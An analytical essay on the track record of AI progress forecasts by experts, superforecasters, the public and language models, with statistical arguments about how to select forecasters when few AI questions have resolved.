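The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts report 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and debate, and could earn money for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

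The experts were not a typical sample of their fields. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

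By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
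| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the results would favor the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022, so anyone who expected fast progress would have done better on every question. If the four amount to a single question, the results favor the experts by a factor of only two to four.

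The AI experts and the climate experts were different people, but both groups expected more of the technology in their field than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the climate experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the climate experts 0.60 million.

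Across all 38 questions, the groups of participants were about equally accurate. The difference between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have failed on the four AI questions, so its success on the full set is no reason to use it for AI. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The evidence that this median beat the no-change rule was weak,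 and there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

The organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025) report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

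The resolved questions have not settled the disagreement. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. This is good evidence against a strong link, but a weak one could have gone undetected. With 38 questions, the reliability of the accuracy scores is probably between about 0.3 and 0.6, which would shrink a true correlation of 0.2 to between 0.11 and 0.15. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Most of the questions were also not about AI, so the results provide little evidence about whether people who forecast AI well in the short run hold distinctive views about its dangers.

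Participants who were best at predicting the other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. If the organisers had used that skill to choose whom to trust, they would have favored the less worried forecasters, but the outcomes so far do not support doing so.

One of the questions that resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

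### Earlier contests on AI benchmarks

Like the superforecasters, forecasters in an earlier, smaller contest were cautious about AI. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley whose group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform for professional forecasters. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the first forecasts with the results.

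| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had considered the MATH and MMLU results very unlikely. The MATH result depended heavily on timing, because a model called Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question resolved. If its developers had released it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Even so, forecasters should have given more probability to a sudden jump. One reader noted that scores on another benchmark, Lambada, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

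Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought this might explain the MMLU miss but not the MATH one. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

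Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the second year. By June 2023 the MATH record was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU record was at the 66th percentile. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranks him and the Metaculus crowd about equal, followed by the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and finally Hypermind.

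This ranking depends on only two benchmarks, and part of it is based on forecasts instead of outcomes. The tournament had asked about 2024, so Steinhardt compared its forecasts with Metaculus's August 2023 forecasts for 2024. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU record would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. This comparison favored Metaculus because it used Metaculus's own forecasts as the standard. But the outcomes later confirmed that the experts had done better than the superforecasters on both benchmarks.

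Some of the superforecasters' error came from not knowing about recent results. In the tournament's opening stage, their 95th percentile forecast for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50.3%. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard of Minerva.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from these contests that machine learning researchers improved by the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The evidence that the researchers improved is weak, because none had registered forecasts in the first year and Steinhardt had judged them from informal conversations. He suspects that people take more care over formal forecasts, and that the experts who register them are better than average.

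Metaculus did well in Steinhardt's contest but less well on a longer list of questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored its forecasts on 69 resolved questions from a set of 111. The average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on the site. A forecast that treats every value in the range as equally likely scores zero. The AI forecasts therefore beat an uninformed forecast by much less than usual, though this may be because AI questions are harder.

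Prieto also tested for bias and found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so there was no evidence of bias across all the questions. Forecasts made about two years ahead were no less accurate than those made less than a year ahead. Most of the questions resolved before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the results are a limited guide to the years since.

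An even earlier project by Metaculus and the AI Index gathered 2,700 predictions on 100 questions between December 2018 and December 2019. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions that had resolved. That is better than always forecasting 50%, but it is hard to judge how good the score is without a base rate for those questions.

### Predictions for 2025

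At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited the public to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 people answered. Most had heard of the survey on X or through AI Digest's newsletter. As a group they expected fast progress, with half expecting machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports the results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

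| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55–72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |
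| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The starting figures for two benchmarks are ranges because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the scores sharply. The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was the most accurate in the table, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it.

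The forecasters were also fairly well calibrated on benchmarks, where those who gave 80% confidence intervals captured the result 70% to 87% of the time. For revenue, they did so only 58% of the time. The survey had given them an outdated starting point, since the companies' combined annualised revenue was already about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But even tripling that, the high end of the growth many respondents expected, gives only $19.2 billion. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third of the 421, predicted about $17 billion.

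The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. OpenAI raised all three ratings that could be scored. The median forecasts had been 60%, 65% and 30%, which give an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. The 30% forecast was for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where many respondents doubted that models would give much help to non-experts.

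These results suggest that forecasters can predict benchmark scores a year ahead reasonably well when they have a recent trend to extend. But five benchmarks over one year are not enough evidence to show that forecasters have corrected the earlier bias.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger and more regular survey in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly rounds of questions to 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The Institute plans to run the survey for three years. Because the same people answer repeatedly, it should eventually show which of them forecast AI well.

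Few of the questions can be scored yet, and some never will be. The panel forecasts how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of electricity or the printing press, but the Institute says it will not resolve that question because the answer is subjective. Another question is what share of panelists will say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. The Institute at first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, but a panelist who is sure that progress will be rapid and expects only 60% of the others to agree should answer 60% for rapid. The Institute corrected its wording after a reader pointed this out.

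Three forecasts already look too low, though the dates for resolving them have not arrived.

In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, the previous best models solved one each, and the median forecast amounted to about two. On such a small test, the best score among many models is partly luck. The experts still underestimated progress, but saying that GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 forecast five years early exaggerates their error.

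In spring 2026 the panel forecast the record 80% time horizon at the end of the year, as measured by METR, a group that tests AI models. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record can only rise, so the public's median is already too low. The other two medians will also be too low if a model raises the record by another 25 minutes by December.

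The panel's forecast about mathematics has held up worst. The question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025, and their median probabilities were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

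Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs. Only a week earlier, forecasters had expected the hypothesis to remain unproved until 2035, according to the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

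The medians for 2027 and 2030 look close to a base rate. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium Prize Problem in the 25 years since the prizes began. If solutions kept arriving at that rate and AI helped with the next one, the chance of a solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. Many panelists with low forecasts cited this record. It was a reasonable starting point, but it allowed for almost no speedup in mathematics from AI.

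Some panelists gave low forecasts for a different reason. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so they thought a yes by 2027 was almost impossible however good AI became. The institute has withheld the money for now. It says mathematicians must understand and accept a proof even if a computer has checked it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). But the question asks whether AI solved a problem, not whether anyone won the prize, so scores on it will partly measure how panelists read the rules.

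If the questions for all three dates resolve as yes, the median expert's Brier scores will be 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16, but a single event decided all three. Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers, so the event does little to separate the two groups. It separates individual experts more clearly, because a quarter of them had put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more and another quarter had put it at 10% or less.

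Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower AI progress than experts do on every question. The panel's superforecasters gave a median estimate of 2028 for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, while its experts gave 2030. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. The gap between the two groups in the 2022 tournament may therefore be a poor guide to which one to trust now.

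### Whether a forecaster who leans fast would look skilled

If most people underestimate AI progress, someone who always expects faster progress will get good scores without knowing anything else. For example, two forecasters might answer ten questions about whether AI will reach some milestone within a year, where five milestones are fairly easy and five are hard. One can tell the easy milestones from the hard ones, and gives the easy ones 60% and the hard ones 30%. The other can't tell them apart, and gives all ten 70% because she expects fast progress.

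| | Milestones reached | Tells easy from hard | Says 70% to everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast year | 5 easy, 3 hard | 0.245 | 0.17 |
| Slow year | 3 easy, 0 hard | 0.165 | 0.37 |

In the year of fast progress, the forecaster who cannot tell more likely events from less likely ones has a much better Brier score than the other forecaster. Asking more questions in the same year would not reveal this inability, because the pace of progress affects all ten questions.

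As in the fast year, progress was faster than the median forecast on the four AI questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and in the three forecasts from the expert panel. Leaning toward faster progress would have made these forecasts more accurate.

The 2025 survey is a better test because it included both forecasts that were too high and forecasts that were too low. Respondents who expected transformative AI by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the others but did not score better, averaging −0.014 against 0.059 for people with later dates, where higher is better. The difference was not significant (p = 0.39) and was tiny compared with the spread among individuals, whose scores ran from about −6 to 2. Forecasting faster progress helped on Cybench and hurt on SWE-bench Verified. This comparison covers only the benchmarks. Higher forecasts would have done better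 on revenue, where the median forecast was barely half the actual figure.

Forecasts can also overestimate AI progress. In 2025, the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario predicted a best SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimated that progress was about 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario overestimated progress, though by less than many experts underestimated it.

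Cotra, who is usually among those expecting fast progress, underestimated AI progress in 2026. In January she named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year, and five harder ones at about 20%. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence, scores them as of August 13. AI had clearly completed two of the easier tasks, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest Mathematical Olympiad problem, and probably a third. It had also arguably completed one of the harder ones, proving results worthy of a top mathematics journal. Her probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, so the August count was already close. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She judged the results herself and several were ambiguous, but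 she had no obvious reason to exaggerate her own error.

Forecasts of AI capabilities therefore still tend to be too low, most clearly in mathematics and software, but this is not true of everything about AI. The 2025 respondents expected public concern to rise about three times as high as it did, and Cotra found that AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding. A skilled forecaster should predict both the general pace and these differences.

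Little evidence so far suggests that accurate forecasters agree about the pace of AI progress. Murphy and colleagues divided the members of the public in their panel by how accurate they had been in other studies, and found that neither accurate nor inaccurate forecasters systematically expected more AI progress.

### How well models forecast AI

There is much less evidence on how well language models forecast AI developments. The headline scores from ForecastBench and Metaculus's tournaments combine all subjects, and few of the questions are about AI. Science and technology made up only 4% of the ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues tabulated, and only some of those can have been about AI. At that share, the 200 questions that superforecasters answered in 2024 would include about eight on science and technology. By Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula, the smallest edge in Brier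 score that can be reliably detected with eight questions is about 0.13, five times the superforecasters' lead over the best model that year.

Metaculus's contests between bots and professionals have the same problem. They have included AI questions, but in spring 2026 the professionals and bots had only 99 questions in common, across all topics. If ten of those had been about AI, the standard error on those ten would have been nearly six points, far larger than the 1.25-point gap between the two teams on all 99.

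*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, criticizes live benchmarks for including many questions of little relevance to any particular field, such as chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. A system that predicts next week's chess ratings well shows that it can extend a data series. That skill would help it forecast AI benchmark scores, but probably not a proof nobody expected.

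Models also have a particular disadvantage in forecasting AI, because their training data ends before the newest AI systems appear. Web search can make up for some of this, but models can still misjudge what AI can already do. When Cotra had Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol help her judge which of her milestones AI had reached, Fable thought an AI agent had probably already organised a children's party without anyone documenting it, and Sol thought not. Fable also judged at first that AI could make a coherent four-minute film from a short prompt, but when Cotra asked the models for the best examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. One exercise with two models doesn't show how often this happens, but a forecaster who is wrong about what AI can do today will predict next year's abilities from the wrong starting point.

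## Choosing forecasters when few AI questions have resolved

Someone who wants forecasts about AI in 2030 or 2040 has to choose forecasters now, based on track records with few AI questions and almost no long-range ones. Waiting for more questions to resolve helps less than one might expect, because the delay affects which questions get scored and whether the scores still apply to any current forecaster.

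### What happens while questions stay open

Questions that resolve early are a biased sample. If a question asks whether something will happen by 2030, it can resolve before 2030 only as yes. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether AI will reach some milestone within four years. Each milestone has a 40% chance, and the ones that happen are spread evenly over the period. After one year, ten questions have resolved, all as yes. On these ten, a forecaster who correctly said 40% every time has a Brier score of 0.36, and one who said 90% every time has a score of 0.01. Once all 100 have resolved, their scores are 0.24 and 0.49.

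The expert panel's question about the Millennium Prize Problems is a real example. The proofs of autumn 2026 may settle it years early, while questions about milestones that AI has not reached stay open. Scoring only questions whose planned resolution dates have passed fixes this problem, but it leaves even fewer questions to score.

Questions with early deadlines also tend to cover different subjects from those with later deadlines. One-year questions are easy to write about benchmark scores or company revenues, but hard to write about the effects of AI that people most want to know about.

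The best models often score close to a benchmark's maximum before a long-range question about it resolves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that leading benchmarks often saturate in this way within two years of release. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020, and by 2024 several models scored over 86%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score. A question about the MMLU record in 2030 therefore can't distinguish forecasters who expected progress to slow after 2024 from those who expected it to speed up. Asking when AI will reach a given score helps a little, but using measures without a maximum, such as METR's time horizons, helps more.

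Developers replace language models faster than long-range questions resolve. ForecastBench collects forecasts up to ten years ahead, so some forecasts that AI systems submitted in 2026 will resolve in 2036, when nobody is likely to be using those systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives a rough idea of how quickly a score goes out of date. On its scale, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scores 0, the best current model without extra software scores 20, and professional superforecasters score 35. Some of these figures are guesses, but they suggest that models without extra software gained 20 points in about three years and are now 15 points behind the professionals.

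People change more slowly than language models. Forecasting skill lasted fairly well over the Good Judgment Project's four years, but small yearly changes add up over long horizons. If people's lasting skill had a correlation of 0.9 from one year to the next, and the correlation kept falling at that rate, it would be 0.43 after eight years. Forecasters' attention can fade faster than their skill. Half of the experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament dropped out within months.

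### Accuracy at longer horizons

Technology forecasts seem to get much worse beyond ten years. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a 2013 study by Fye and coworkers in which about 38 to 39% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, compared with 14% at 11 years or more. These success rates don't show whether the forecasters were overconfident, because a forecaster who gave each of the distant predictions a 14% chance would have been well calibrated.

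Studies of probability forecasts over shorter periods have less consistent results. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav analysed forecasts from two public sites, Metaculus and PredictionBook. On both sites, forecasts of the same question got more accurate as its resolution approached, but questions with short horizons were not clearly easier than questions with long ones. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) likewise found that longer horizons did not reduce the accuracy of predictions by staff at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

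The likely explanation is that people ask different questions about the distant future. Five-year questions are often about things that change slowly, while one-month questions are often about things in the news whose outcome is in doubt, so comparing them mixes the effect of the horizon with the effect of the subject. Prieto's finding that accuracy in the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament did not fall with the horizon has a related problem. The tournament's horizons ran from six months to more than six years, and the longest-horizon questions must have been among the 42 that had no clear outcome by June 2023.

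The longest test of probability forecasts comes from Philip Tetlock's study of political experts. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast 40 possible changes to borders. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a fair chance of predicting them.

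| Subject | Experts' Brier score | Non-experts' Brier score | Increase in Brier score per extra year of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Changes to borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts beat both the non-experts and a rule that used hindsight to forecast the actual frequency of change for each period. On borders, expertise made no difference, and accuracy fell 2.5 times as fast with the horizon as it did on nuclear weapons. The experts kept their advantage on nuclear weapons at longer horizons, which is encouraging because it suggests that an advantage at five years may last for 25.

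But the evidence is thin. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers, and the same event often counted at several horizons. Pakistan's 1998 tests counted in all three 1997 forecasts. The statistical test of the experts' lead still treated 126 combinations of country and horizon as independent. Tetlock and colleagues call the samples small and the measure of expertise crude. They compared groups and did not test whether the individuals who did best at five years also did best at 25.

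Their data on nuclear war show how much a long record can depend on whether one event happens. The nuclear weapons experts had given a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the other forecasters had given 13%. Because there was no war by 2022, the experts' Brier scores on their 10- and 25-year forecasts averaged 0.01, compared with 0.06 for the others. If a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have averaged 0.85 and the others 0.73. The two groups gave similar estimates for the next 50 years, 29% and 30%, so knowing which group had the better record would have made almost no difference to a forecast for 2047.

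Economists' forecasts suggest another reason why short-run results may be a poor guide to long-run accuracy. *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?* (Crump, Eusepi and colleagues, 2025) examines individual forecasts of 16 US economic variables, made between 1998 and 2016 at horizons from one quarter to up to 11 years. The economists who were most optimistic about the next quarter were often not the most optimistic about the long run. The study ranked people by optimism rather than accuracy, so it does not test skill. Still, if short-run and long-run views are only weakly related, a forecaster who was right to be optimistic about the next quarter could be either optimistic or pessimistic about the next decade.

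Old forecasts about AI don't settle which forecasters to choose either. Coefficient Giving notes that past forecasts are often worded too vaguely to judge, and that this tends to be worse for long-range ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, which could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. The Forecasting Research Institute expects better evidence when the next questions from its 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. It plans to check whether people who were accurate over about three years were also accurate over five to eight years.

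### Why ten AI questions can count as two

Scarcity is worse than the count of resolved questions suggests, because the general pace of AI progress affects many questions at once.

Let e be the standard deviation of the luck in a forecaster's score on one question, and let r be the correlation between the luck on any two questions. When the forecaster answers n questions, the variance of the luck in her average score is

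(e²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

With m independent questions it would be e²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of questions:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

Ten questions with a correlation r of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent questions. Adding more questions with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 in this case. A hundred such questions count as 1.98.

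The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the true figure depends on how the questions were chosen. In the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, errors on benchmarks and errors on other measures of AI progress went in opposite directions, so you can learn more about a forecaster from a mixed set of questions than from benchmarks alone. Suppose questions on the same subject have a correlation of 0.5 and questions on different subjects are uncorrelated. Ten questions then count as 3.3 independent questions if they are split evenly between two subjects, and as 6.7 if they are split evenly among five.

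### A short AI record or a long general one

Suppose that panelists' true skill on AI questions has a standard deviation of 0.02 in Brier score, and that the luck in a score on one question has a standard deviation of 0.2. To choose forecasters, the organiser ranks the panelists by their past scores on AI questions and keeps the top tenth.

On a bell curve, the top tenth score 1.755 standard deviations better than average. Some of that lead is luck, so the expected gain in true skill is

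1.755 × 0.02 × c,

where c is the correlation between people's measured scores and their true skill. It equals the square root of the score reliability.

| Resolved AI questions | Correlation with true AI skill | Gain from picking the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 400, independent | 0.89 | 0.031 |
| 10, independent | 0.30 | 0.011 |
| 10, correlated at 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.005 |

An organiser who knew every forecaster's skill exactly would gain 0.035. Judging skill from 400 independent questions would give her most of that gain, while judging it from ten related questions would give her about a seventh.

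The same people may have long records on other subjects. Suppose each has answered 300 independent general questions about politics and economics, with the same spread of skill and the same amount of luck. Their scores then correlate at 0.87 with their true skill on general questions. Let t, the transfer correlation, be the correlation between true skill on general questions and true skill on AI questions. The general record then correlates at 0.87 × t with true skill on AI questions.

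The ten related AI questions have a correlation of 0.13, so the general record is the better guide if t is above about 0.15. If the ten questions were independent, t would have to be above about 0.35 for the general record to be better. With a t of 0.5, picking the top tenth of forecasters by general record would gain 0.015, three times as much as picking them by the ten related questions.

The break-even point depends on the assumptions. When everyone answers the same questions, much of the luck cancels. If that cuts the luck per question to 0.1, the general record needs a t above 0.27, or above 0.56 if the AI questions are independent. People may also differ more in skill on AI questions than on others. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a question such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may involve almost no chance, because someone who fully understood AI and economics could work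 out nearly everything about it. If the spread of skill on AI questions were 0.04 instead of 0.02, with the original amount of luck, the break-even point would be about 0.30.

No study of AI forecasts appears to have estimated t. The nearest evidence is the Good Judgment Project's finding that accuracy carried over between regions and types of question, which suggests a transfer correlation well above 0.15 within politics and economics. The superforecasters' poor results on AI in the 2022 tournament are a reason not to assume the same for AI. But those results compare two groups with different knowledge, whereas t concerns differences between individuals.

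Estimating t takes many people as well as many questions, because luck in both the general and AI scores weakens the correlation between them. If t were 0.5, scores on 300 general questions and ten related AI questions would have a correlation of only about 0.06. A study would need about 2,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With an effective number of 25 AI questions, about 210 people would be enough. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel may be able to estimate t in a few years, because the Forecasting Research Institute already knows how accurate many of the panel's members of the public were in other studies.

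For now, 0.15 is a low threshold for t, so an organiser with only a handful of AI outcomes should probably give more weight to general records. The AI questions can still help. If t is 0.3, the general record alone has a correlation of 0.26 with true AI skill, and the best combination of the two records has a correlation of 0.29. The threshold rises as AI outcomes accumulate. With an effective number of 25 AI questions, the general record is the better guide only if t is above about 0.52.

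Both records consist mostly of short-run questions, so the gain from choosing forecasters by record needs a further discount for forecasts about 2040. If only half of the correlation carries over to long horizons, the comparison between the two records stays the same, but the gain from choosing by general record with a t of 0.5 falls from 0.015 to 0.008.

### Writing more questions automatically

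Software can now write forecasting questions in bulk. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that started from 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles, in the autumn of 2025. AI agents with web access turned these into 14,073 questions with precise criteria. Other agents checked each question's quality, whether it was ambiguous and whether software could resolve it. Filtering and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, all due to resolve by the end of the year.

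In January 2026, three AI agents looked up each outcome, and a fourth, built on a different model, joined when they disagreed. A human forecaster checked 100 of the results and found two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have cancelled. From these four errors, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that about 3.9% of the questions needed cancelling, compared with roughly 8% on Metaculus.

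An error rate of this size is tolerable for most purposes. If 2% of answers are wrong, the best forecast for an event that is certain to happen becomes 98%, so the errors hurt confident forecasters slightly more than cautious ones. The human checker took 13 minutes per question even with AI assistance, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours.

Adding more questions does not necessarily add many independent ones. Of the 1,499 questions, 84 concerned hurricanes and extreme weather, including whether the 2025 Atlantic season would have at least 15 named storms, whether it would have at least four major hurricanes, and whether its total storm energy would pass a threshold. To check for duplicates, Bosse and colleagues had a model rate how similar pairs of questions were, and it found none. But questions about different things can still depend on the same cause, as these three do.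 If the average correlation across the set were only 0.05, the 1,499 questions would count as about 20 independent questions.

The set also has little bearing on AI, which was not one of its 12 topics. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that starting from news favors current affairs over science and technology. They found that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved as no. A forecaster who learned to expect delay would do well on these questions, but the same habit has led to poor forecasts of AI benchmark results. Bosse and colleagues suggest AI development as a subject for future question sets, and their method could produce such questions if it started from texts about AI.

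### Frequent tournaments and conditional questions

Spreading AI questions over time provides more independent evidence than asking them all at once. Suppose that questions from the same half-year have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, and that questions from different half-years are uncorrelated. A tournament that asks 250 questions at once has an effective number of about five independent questions, while five tournaments of 50 questions, one per half-year, have about 23. If t were 0.5, the invented panel would need about 23 for its AI record to match the 300 general questions, which would take two and a half years on this schedule.

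This calculation is optimistic because a trend, such as faster progress than most people expect, can last for several half-years. But forecasters can also learn from one round to the next, and those who do will score better because their forecasting has improved.

Horizons of 6 to 24 months are a sensible compromise for such tournaments. Forecasts a few weeks ahead mostly test whether forecasters can extend a data series or know the latest news. Beyond two years, many benchmarks will have saturated and the models that took part will be out of date. The rounds should also overlap as little as possible, since the same surprises can affect the results of both. Two one-year rounds that begin three months apart overlap for nine months.

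*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends forecasting contests on intermediate milestones, and Karger and colleagues want tournaments that hold people accountable for short-term accuracy while testing ways to make progress on long-term disputes. Under either proposal, we would still need to know whether short-term skill carries over to long-term questions. The first paper warns that someone who is well calibrated on precise short-term questions may be poorly calibrated on vague long-term ones.

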